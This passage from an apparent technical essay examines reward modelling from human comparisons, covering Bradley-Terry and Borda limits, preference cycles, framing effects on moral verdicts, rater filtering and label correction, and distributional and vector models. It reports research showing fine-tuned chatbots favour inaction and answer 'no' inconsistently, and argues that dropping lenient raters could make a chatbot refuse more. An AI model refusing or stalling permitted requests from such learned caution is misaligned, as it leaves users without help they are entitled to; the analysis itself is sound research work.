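Raters could also exploit the rule. If everyone who loves the frank answer falsely claimed to prefer the stock reply to the mild one, the mild answer's Borda count would fall to 35% and the frank answer would come first. A paid rater who sees a few random comparisons has little reason to try this, but participants in a public consultation about a chatbot's values might.

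How well the Borda order summarises judgments depends on how hidden context affects them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it matches the order of average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's value and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary moods and slips of judgment may come close to this kind of variation. A framing effect doesn't, because it favours a particular answer, and neither does a moral disagreement in which some raters care much more than others.

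More comparisons can't fix this in general. Suppose half the raters in one population value B three points above A, and the other half value it one point below. In a second population, half value B one point above A, and half value it three points below. Choices split evenly in both populations, so a method that uses only the choices can't distinguish the first, where raters value B more than A on average, from the second, where they value it less.

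### When the Borda theorem doesn't apply

The theorem assumes equal sampling of pairs, unlimited data, and a separate, unrestricted score for every answer. Unequal sampling can change the winner even when there is no cycle. In the example of the frank and mild answers, showing A and B together eight times as often as the other pairs puts A ahead by 0.31. A developer who collects extra judgments on closely matched answers could therefore change the ranking without intending to.

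The result can also fail when the network's features restrict the score. For example, if the score depended only on an answer's length and had to rise or fall steadily with it, an answer of medium length could never rank first, however often it won. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the predicted and observed totals match for each feature rather than for each answer.

Dong and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features that can't distinguish answers that raters treat differently. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as a cycle. Richer features reduce the first but can increase the second, because answers that previously had identical features can now form cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features.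 A larger reward model may therefore distinguish answers better and still be unable to represent the preferences among them.

The fitting method also matters, because the theorem covers only the usual loss. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies spectral methods, which calculate scores from a matrix of comparisons. It shows that a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model can be enough for the resulting ranking to differ from the Borda order. The departure needed shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of options $n$ grows.

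Even when the theorem holds, the Borda order may differ from the order that would remain without the cycle. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) divide the log odds of each choice into a part from scores and a part from cycles. They note that graded judgments from a complete and balanced design can recover the score part, but win-or-lose data aren't guaranteed to.

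For example, suppose A and B are equally good, and both are three points better than C in log odds. A cycle adds 1 to the log odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If raters could report these log odds directly, averaging them would give A and B the same score. But a Bradley-Terry model fit to their choices, with each pair compared equally often, puts A ahead by about 0.66. This is because the cycle raises A's share against B from 50% to 73%, but raises B's share against C only from 95% to 98%, since that share was already near its maximum.

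### When a correct ranking is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* defends reward modelling on the grounds that the scores only need to put answers in the right order, a goal it calls *order consistency*. If the developer generates 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it makes no difference whether that score is 2 or 200. A reward model can achieve order consistency even if every probability it predicts is wrong.

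The paper proposes a simpler method based on this idea. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, instead of modelling pairs. The classifier estimates each answer's chance of winning against a random opponent. When raters see all pairs equally often, this chance is essentially the answer's Borda count, so the classifier and the Bradley-Terry fit should rank the answers in largely the same order.

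The defence works well for the random slips described earlier, as long as the pairs are balanced. It also answers the complaint that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, since another rising curve could produce the same ranking. But it assumes that each answer has a true value, which gives a true order to recover. It also assumes that raters have at least a 50% chance of choosing the better answer in any pair, and that this chance rises as the gap in value grows.

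A cycle violates the first assumption, because no ranking agrees with all the majorities. A framing effect can violate the second. If one wording leads 60% of raters to choose the worse answer, matching their choices more closely makes the reward model worse. When two wordings produce opposite majorities and nobody knows which is right, the defence doesn't determine which order the model should preserve.

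The paper's formal guarantee also has strict conditions. With one choice of constants, a model is certain to order at least 70% of pairs correctly if it matches 99.5% of the labels on new comparisons and raters are right at least 97% of the time on every pair. No model could match that many labels unless the labels were almost free of error, and human comparisons are much noisier, as the repeated judgments in the kidney studies show. The researchers tested the method in more than 12,000 experimental runs, and it may still work well on noisy data, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

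A correct ranking isn't enough for the usual form of RLHF either, because the size of the gaps between scores determines how much variety remains in the language model's answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as scores of 20, 10 and 0. With a penalty weight of 1 and three answers that start out equally likely, the model writes the top answer 67% of the time with the first set and more than 99.9% of the time with the second. Errors that leave the ranking intact can therefore still change what users see.

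### Wording effects in trained chatbots

The calculations above show how training could create or magnify a sensitivity to wording. The closest evidence from trained systems comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

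*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave chatbots and 285 participants from a representative US sample 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The chatbots favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer.

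404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version of the question is whether you would leave the call to help, and the other is whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

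Both biases also appeared in a second study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. They are therefore unlikely to be specific to a few famous thought experiments.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the pretrained version, which had only learned to continue text, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that the kind of fine-tuning matters.

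The comparison doesn't show that a reward model was responsible, because chatbots are usually trained on example answers as well as on preferences, and it doesn't separate the two. It also covers only one family of models. The tendency to say "no" can't be a simple copy of a human framing effect, because people didn't have it. Raters or example answers may have favoured cautious refusals in other conversations, and the model may have generalised this to moral questions. The preference for inaction is easier to explain as amplification, since people often have it too, but the study didn't measure the preferences of the raters whose judgments trained the chatbots.

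*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a two-step causal experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and random differences between training runs on cognitive biases in language models. According to the paper, these biases originate mainly in pretraining, and fine-tuning then modifies them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama comparison, since different biases may have different origins, but it is a good reason not to attribute all of them to fine-tuning.

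Response format can also produce apparent biases. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that Llama 3.1 chose the first response 58% of the time when asked which set was closer to another. With one combination of labels and phrasing, it chose the same response more than 99% of the time. Asking for a justification reduced the preference for the first response in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3. A test of moral wording should therefore also vary the labels and order of the responses.

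Maier told Dolan that collecting people's opinions of chatbot responses isn't enough to detect biases like these. One reason is that a rater usually sees only one version of a question at a time. One rater may find "no, stay on the call" reasonable, and another may think the same of "no, don't ignore your roommate." No comparison includes both replies, so the loss doesn't discourage the contradiction.

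A developer could test the reward model by scoring "yes" and "no" under both wordings. If the model is consistent, the lead of "no" under one wording should equal the lead of "yes" under the other. Suppose "no" leads by 1.2 points when the question is about leaving the call and by 0.4 when it is about staying. Half the difference, 0.4, is the real preference for staying on the call, and the average, 0.8, is a bonus for the word "no". The same calculation separates position bias from quality. Running the test before and after preference training would help show whether the training creates the bonus.

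Cheung and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024. Developers have since changed their models and training methods, so these results don't establish whether chatbots in use in 2026 have the same biases. Finding out would require asking the newer models the same pairs of questions.

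## Deciding which of two conflicting verdicts to train on

A rater reads that pulling a lever will divert a runaway trolley and save five workmen, and she calls the act acceptable. A few days later she reads that pulling the lever will kill a workman on the side track, and she calls it wrong. Both descriptions make clear that pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, so the developer has two conflicting verdicts on the same act and has to decide what to do with them.

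### What each option takes for granted

Suppose 100 raters judge the lever case under both wordings. Sixty are steady: 24 accept the act both times and 36 reject it both times. The other 40 accept it when they read about saving and reject it when they read about killing. The developer has at least five options for those 40:

| Treatment of the 40 raters who reverse | Share accepting the act | What the developer assumes |
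|---|---|---|
| Drop both verdicts | 40% | The conflicting verdicts contain no information, and the steady raters can stand in for the rest |
| Average the two | 44% | The two wordings distort judgment equally in opposite directions |
| Give their verdicts half weight | 42.5% | Consistent raters are better judges |
| Ask again after reflection | 24% to 64% | A rater has a considered view, or can form one |
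| Keep both, with the wording | 64% (saving), 24% (killing) | The wording matters, or someone will decide later whether it should |

Dropping, averaging or down-weighting the conflicting verdicts leaves a majority against the act. Asking the 40 again could reverse that majority if at least 27 of them settle on accepting the act.

Averaging verdicts is safe only when each wording is used equally often. If 80% of the verdicts came from the description about saving, the average would show 56% acceptance of the act, even though most raters whose verdict doesn't change with the wording reject it. Down-weighting an inconsistent rater reduces her influence relative to other people, but it doesn't settle the conflict between her two verdicts because it shrinks both equally. Keeping the wording with each verdict preserves the most information, but a reward model trained on it will learn the framing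 effect, and further training can magnify that effect.

### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

Dropping the conflicting verdicts makes the most sense if they are worthless as evidence. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, gave an argument in 2008 that comes close to this. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in five steps. In simpler words:

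1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions aren't justified without support from other beliefs.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they aren't reliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions aren't justified without support from other beliefs.

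He argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from anything else. The argument also bears on training data, because a label is usually a verdict with no reasons attached.

There is no agreed list of moral truths to check intuitions against, but the second premise lets us detect an error without one. If the wording makes no moral difference, pulling the lever can't be acceptable under one description and wrong under the other, so at least one of the rater's verdicts must be false, even if nobody knows which.

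Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the next two. Most epistemologists allow that an imperfect process can produce justified beliefs, as eyesight does despite its mistakes. So framing undermines the justification for a verdict only if it is sufficiently likely to determine that verdict, rather than just have some effect on it. Framing determines a verdict when the person would have reached the opposite one if the frame alone had changed. Sinnott-Armstrong didn't commit to a cut-off, but he gave a 45% chance of error as an example that is clearly too high.

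Demaree-Cotton estimated the likelihood by comparing the groups in published experiments. In one, people rated how bad it was for a man selling a car to lie about a defect to a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who considered the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who considered the friend first. She concluded that order determined 22% of these judgments and left 78% unchanged. Across the experiments with a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments were unchanged, and the highest figure was 96%. She thinks 80% is good enough for "initial, defeasible" justification, though she admits her intuition about this isn't very strong.

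Four of her 30 significant results were below 70%. Three came from the experiment about Karl and the railway workers, which had only 25 people in each order. The fourth came from changing the person facing the dilemma from "Jim" to "you". She suspects this change is morally relevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

Her figures need two adjustments, which pull in opposite directions. As with the disease problem, the difference between two groups is only the minimum share of people who would switch. In the car experiment, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people might have answered differently in the other order, so between 54% and 78% would have kept their view. On the other hand, a verdict that depends on the frame isn't always wrong. If half the raters see each wording, and each frame-dependent rater is right under one of them,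 then half of the frame-dependent verdicts are right. A 20% chance that the frame determines the verdict therefore adds only a 10% chance of error. (People can also be consistently wrong, which no framing experiment would detect.)

On balance, her reply rebuts the claim that framing makes moral judgments worthless. Discarding every verdict from a question with a framing effect would lose a lot of information.

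### Why the reply is weaker for contested cases

Demaree-Cotton also argues that the experiments exaggerate the problem, because most use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. Research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, so she expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau similarly says that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child.

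This is plausible, but it should not reassure developers much, because raters are most useful on the cases that divide people. OpenAI, for example, chose prompts with conflicting values for CoVal. Suppose the frame determines 2% of verdicts on ordinary cases and 20% on contested ones. If 5% of users' questions are contested, the frame determines about 3% of verdicts across all questions. If half the cases in the labelling queue are contested, it determines 11%. In the kidney studies, ordinary inconsistency was similarly close to zero on easy comparisons and much higher on divisive ones.

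Ghafouri and colleagues note that some developers remove items on which raters disagree. This makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but the reward model must then extrapolate to the cases where guidance was most needed.

Labelling also exposes a rater to several influences at once, such as the wording, the previous case and the page layout. Demaree-Cotton considers the objection that their effects might accumulate. If each of three influences had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one would determine it is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. She replies that nobody had studied how such influences interact, and that they could equally overlap or cancel out, so the 49% only illustrates what might happen.

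She also points out that a 20% average could mean that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. The difference matters for choosing between the options above, because removing or down-weighting particular raters could work well in the second case but would do little in the first. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

Even if framing rarely changes which verdict people reach, it can change how strongly they hold it. Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy.

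Wording that changes the strength of a verdict without reversing it is a problem for reward modelling too. In PluriHarms, both requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems had average ratings on the harmful side of the scale, but a developer who used those averages as penalties would punish one request 15 points more than the other. Comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer, but the size of the majority partly reflects it. If one wording produces an 80% majority for an answer and another produces 60%, the same answer wins, but the fitted reward gap, which further training depends on, falls from 1.39 to 0.41.

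*The (Un)reliability of Moral Judgments*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways to respond to such evidence. People can deny that the studies are valid, deny that they apply to the situations that matter, accept that reliability is limited and do nothing about it, or accept it and try to do better. Demaree-Cotton's point about everyday judgments is an example of the second response. The fourth seems most sensible for contested labels, and it requires some idea of what went wrong in each case.

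### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each. Their examples come from PRISM, where some people scored the same chatbot response twice:

| Type | Example | Two scores | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A polite reply to a thank-you message | 100 and 50 | Exclude or down-weight |
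| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | Cookbook advice for a user who had asked for a story about food | 100 and 50 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

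The lever verdicts would probably count as a constructed preference, because the rater changed her answer when the wording changed. On this view the developer shouldn't throw them away. They give some evidence that she cares about saving lives and about not killing, but they don't show how she weighs one against the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the alternative of treating all inconsistency as noise and building a better model of it, because a single noise model would blur important distinctions. A rater who answers at random has no preference to estimate, and one whose answers follow the wording shows a pattern that the reward model shouldn't learn. Ghafouri and colleagues do accept that if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference.

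The proposal is sound as a list of possible causes, but harder to use to classify cases. Two rows have the same pair of scores, 100 and 50, and only the researchers' reading of the content distinguishes them. Errors here matter because a developer who mistakes a constructed preference for a non-attitude will delete it.

To improve the question, they suggest asking about specific qualities separately or telling raters how to prioritise them, as in "prioritize accuracy over fluency". That works for accuracy and fluency, but in the lever case, telling raters how to weigh five lives against a killing would answer the moral question for them.

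### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of the less consistent half. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages.

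Both headline figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, though the paper's abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. The average for all raters lies about midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the sum of both counts, 28, out of about 150. If it is the sum, keeping only consistent raters changes roughly one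 verdict in nine rather than one in five.

Chance would also change some verdicts. If 60% of raters consider a request harmful, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Repeated draws average out some of this noise, but a fair test would also compare the results with those from a random half of the raters. The *less* consistent half changed 11 verdicts, which suggests that any split of the pool might change several.

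More importantly, the stricter raters may not really have been more consistent. The researchers measured consistency indirectly, by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings, and treated a low ratio as consistent.

A rival explanation is that people who rate near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't always remove this problem. Suppose two raters each judge five harmless requests and five self-harm requests of increasing severity. Both give the harmless ones 0. For the self-harm requests, the strict rater gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the lenient rater gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both apply a clear standard, and neither rates a more severe request lower. Yet when the variance of the self-harm ratings is divided by the variance of all ten ratings, the strict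 rater's ratio is 0.03 and the lenient rater's is 0.69.

The strict rater's scores bunch at the top of the scale within the theme, while the harmless requests keep the comparison variance high. The measure would therefore make strict raters look more consistent even if the two groups were equally steady. This may not explain the whole correlation, but the analysis doesn't rule it out. Repeating items word for word would be a better test, especially with items that both groups rate near the middle of the scale.

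Until someone runs that test, dropping raters flagged as inconsistent risks removing the lenient ones. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests, and the developer might mistake this change in values for an improvement in data quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question. They found that raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the variation in inconsistency. Inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate group of bad ones. If the measure is informative, this is evidence that most of the inconsistency doesn't come from a few identifiable people.

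### Letting a model correct the labels

Large datasets have too many questionable labels for people to review, so some developers correct them automatically. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI did this with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels using search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines for each comparison. Language models then labelled more comparisons, with similar human-checked ones as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for comparisons it got wrong, and collected more like them. After eight rounds they had about a million comparisons.

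The second stage was automated. If the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%, the comparison could stay unchanged. Otherwise, language models made the final judgment. In another check, the researchers used a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels. They kept comparisons whose labels agreed with this model and with either the language models or the first reward model.

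This process left 26 million comparisons for the main models and discarded 14 million. The researchers then "recycled" discarded comparisons by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Adding these to the training data raised one model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncorrected comparisons had not improved on the initial model. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong and that correcting them helped.

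In a comparison of filtering methods, language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score. In a separate experiment, human checking added 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure. So it may be better to help raters judge well the first time than to repair their verdicts afterwards. But the full procedure included guidelines on what counted as a good answer, which could account for some of the added agreement on value questions.

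Changing a minority label usually corrects a mistake if the question is about arithmetic, but on a moral question it may remove a view that some raters really hold. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and the reward model has learned this split correctly. It gives each label for A a probability of 70%, so those labels stay, and each label for B a probability of 30%, so those go to the language models. If the language models also favour A and the developer swaps the labels, the data become unanimous. The reward gap between A and B should be 0.85, but no finite gap can fit unanimous data. Deleting the minority labels would have the same effect.

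In the lever case, automatic correction could settle the conflict for bad reasons. If earlier data mostly described such acts as saving people, the reward model would tend to predict acceptance, and the rater's verdict against the act would look like an error. Correcting it would favor the verdict given under the more common wording, and the corrected data would then appear to confirm that verdict.

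Higher benchmark scores can't rule this out. Most of the benchmarks have a designated right answer. One measures real human preferences, and the model's score on it rose from 77.3 to 79.8 with recycling. But that score depends only on whether the model picks the more popular answer, so a model that predicts 70% support for A scores the same as one that predicts 100%.

Liu and colleagues had language models tag each comparison by how objective and how controversial it was. They used the tags to collect a varied set of comparisons and to tailor the instructions for human checkers. A developer could also use the tags to decide which labels a machine may change. It would be reasonable to let the machine correct labels on objective questions, and to leave labels on controversial ones alone or send them back to people.

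### Whether the later verdict is better

If the developer sends the lever case back to the rater, her new verdict may differ from the earlier ones, and the latest answer is not necessarily the most considered. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither depends on why the person's preference changed.

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics, which either fatigue or practice could explain. Their earlier choices are better evidence of what they think when they consider all the facts if the cause was fatigue, and their later choices are better if it was practice. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

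Training methods that give more weight to recent choices assume that people changed their verdicts because they learned something, while noise-robust methods assume that the changes are random. Choosing between them without knowing why the verdicts changed builds a guess about the cause into the training.

Asking people to reflect doesn't reliably help either. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers and other academics pause and encouraged them to consider variants of the case or other ways of describing it, the order effects didn't shrink. But they didn't show participants where their own answers conflicted. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing inconsistencies to people who keep weighing many factors in each case, but they didn't test this.

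A developer could test whether confronting raters with their conflicting verdicts makes their views more stable, using 200 raters who reversed their verdicts on the lever when the description changed. A random half would see both descriptions and both of their earlier verdicts, then give a single verdict on the act. The other half would judge the case again without this review. A week later, everyone would judge a new description of the same act. If 85% of the first group repeated their latest verdict, compared with 60% of the second, then confronting the conflict had made their views more stable.

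The developer should also vary which description appears first. If 70% of raters settle on acceptance when the description about saving comes first, but only 50% do when the other description comes first, the revised verdicts still depend on framing. Stability isn't enough by itself, since a rater may repeat her revised verdict just to seem consistent. Asking raters for a reason would help, but it may favour principles that are easy to state, such as saving the most lives.

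Some raters will read both descriptions and still find both verdicts convincing. The Experimental Philosophy Blog distinguishes unstable intuitions from stable ones that contradict each other. For example, someone may always think that luck shouldn't affect blame, yet always blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. Asking them again won't produce a better answer, because their intuitions are already stable. A forced choice would hide the conflict, so the revision task should include the option "I still find both convincing", and the developer should keep the original verdicts alongside the revised one.

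## Choosing a preference model that does not assume one stable score

A developer who keeps conflicting verdicts needs a model that can use them. The Bradley-Terry model turns them into one score per answer. Other models let an answer's score vary, add a term for cycles, or replace the score with a list of numbers, and each can represent something that the Bradley-Terry model can't. Some need data that an ordinary labelling project doesn't collect.

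### Giving each answer a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model returns a range of possible scores for each answer. The range represents how an answer's value varies across raters or instructions, rather than a shortage of data, so it can stay wide however many comparisons the developer collects.

In the simpler version, each answer gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a bell curve of scores. The predicted chance that a rater chooses A over B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

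$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. The loss works as it does for the Bradley-Terry model, so the method uses ordinary comparisons and needs only one extra output from the network. A *categorical* version replaces the bell curve with a list of possible scores and a probability for each, so it can show when raters split into two groups.

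In the earlier example of the frank, mild and stock answers, raters chose the frank answer over each of the others 60% of the time and the mild answer over the stock reply 90% of the time, but the Bradley-Terry model ranked the mild answer first. The bell-curve model can nearly match these percentages by giving the frank answer a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 20. The mild answer gets a mean of 1.3 and the stock reply a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.7. The frank answer now has the highest mean, and the developer can see from its wide spread that raters disagree about it.

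The model can't estimate these spreads from a single pair of answers, because a small lead with narrow curves can predict the same percentage as a large lead with wide ones. It has to infer them from how an answer, or similar answers to other prompts, fared against several alternatives.

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of the } \sigma^2},$$

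which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves. The rest comes from hidden context. The three answers above have an $r^2$ of only 0.04.

The researchers tested this measure on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without information on which question each label answered. But the bell-curve version gave 0.53 for the combined labels, and the categorical version gave the same figure for the harmlessness labels alone, so a developer needs a comparison figure from the same kind of model, trained on the same kind of data labeled by a single known standard.

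The spread can also change which answers the developer rewards. Instead of ranking answers by their means, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried ranking them by the first percentile, a score that an answer would exceed 99% of the time. They used the same 187 jailbreak pairs as before:

| Model trained on both sets of labels | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
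| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models did worse than Bradley-Terry when they ranked responses by mean score. In one pair, a user asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The response that complied had a higher mean score than the refusal, but also a wider spread, so its first percentile was lower.

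Caution works well here because disagreement between the two standards signals danger. On moral questions, the same caution would penalise any answer that divides raters. The frank answer's first percentile is about −41, compared with −0.3 for the mild answer and −1.6 for the stock reply, so even the stock reply would outrank it. A developer who trains a chatbot this way is choosing to have it avoid taking sides.

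A spread of scores also represents cycles poorly. The bell-curve version can't represent them because the answer with the higher mean always wins at least half the time. The categorical version can represent weak cycles, like the three lotteries described earlier, each of which usually pays more than the next. But with three independent spreads, the win rates around the cycle can't all exceed about 62%, so the model can't represent a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time.

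### Splitting choices into a ranking and a cycle

Okahara and colleagues represent cycles directly, using a result from Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that can split flows around a network into simpler parts. Let $m_{AB}$ be the log odds that raters choose A over B. Then

$$m_{AB} = (s_A - s_B) + c_{AB},$$

where the scores $s$ form the transitive part and $c$ is the cyclic part. If the log odds are known for every pair, an answer's score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the total number of answers. The cyclic part is whatever remains.

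In the earlier cycle of three 70% majorities, each majority has log odds of 0.85. A's log odds are +0.85 against B and −0.85 against C, so they sum to zero, as do B's and C's. All three scores are therefore zero, and the whole 0.85 is cyclic. If raters were choosing at random, the scores would also be zero, but so would the cyclic part. The Bradley-Terry model has no cyclic part, so it ties the three answers in both cases and can't distinguish them.

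Most cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A. The scores are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C:

| Comparison | Log odds | Part from the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

The scores alone would rank A above C and C above B, but the cyclic part reverses both preferences. The cyclic part accounts for 69% of the sum of the squared log odds, so a ranking leaves out most of the pattern shared by these raters' choices.

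Noise produces a cyclic part in almost any set of observed percentages. Okahara and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian model that pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data clearly support it. The model also estimates the probability that preferences satisfy weak or strong stochastic transitivity, and can attribute part of a cycle to recorded features of the pairs.

This method needs more data than the Bradley-Terry model. With ten answers, the Bradley-Terry model has nine free parameters, and the cyclic part adds another 36. The developer needs repeated comparisons of a fixed set of options, such as five styles of answer or ten chatbots, because the method doesn't use the text of an answer and can't score a new one. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests among animals, so its performance on human judgments is unknown.

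### Replacing the score with a vector

A reward model has to handle answers it has never seen. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces a *general preference model*, which reads an answer and returns a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a score. With two numbers per answer, $x$ and $y$, the log odds of choosing A over B are

$$m_{AB} = x_A\,y_B - y_A\,x_B.$$

If $y$ is 1 for every answer, this reduces to $x_A - x_B$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, each answer can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. A beats B if turning anticlockwise from A reaches B in less than half a turn, and the margin depends on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. Three arrows of length 0.99, spaced a third of a turn apart, reproduce the 70% cycle. Vectors with enough components can represent any pattern of preferences among a given number of answers.

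The model still processes each answer only once, so comparing 64 answers with one another takes 64 passes, while a model that processes two answers together needs one pass for each of the 2,016 pairs. Swapping the two answers in a comparison only flips the sign of the log odds, so the model adds no position bias of its own.

In the paper's most striking result, the general preference model correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in four cyclic sets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The Bradley-Terry result is better than it looks, because a single score can get at most 67% right. Any ranking of three answers gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong.

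More importantly, these are the artificial cycles mentioned earlier, not choices that people made. The researchers built them from AI-generated ratings of answers in the UltraFeedback dataset by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, they recorded A as better than B because it was more honest, B as better than C because it was more helpful, and C as better than A because it was more honest. The order is C, A, B on honesty, and B beats C on helpfulness. If the developer added the criterion to the reward model's input, ordinary scores could fit all three comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that the vector model can store a cycle, but not that human preferences require such a model.

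### A hybrid of scores and vectors

Vectors cannot easily represent a common situation in which one answer is clearly best and the others form a cycle. With two numbers per answer, the three vectors in a cycle are spread around the full circle, so no fourth vector can beat them all. Longer vectors help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed length, there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single vector.

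Their solution is to learn a score and a vector together:

$$m_{AB} = (r_A - r_B) + \text{cyclic term from the two vectors}.$$

If the best answer's score is high enough, it ranks ahead of the others regardless of any cycle among them. Okahara and colleagues use the same split between a score and a cyclic part, but here a neural network predicts both from the text.

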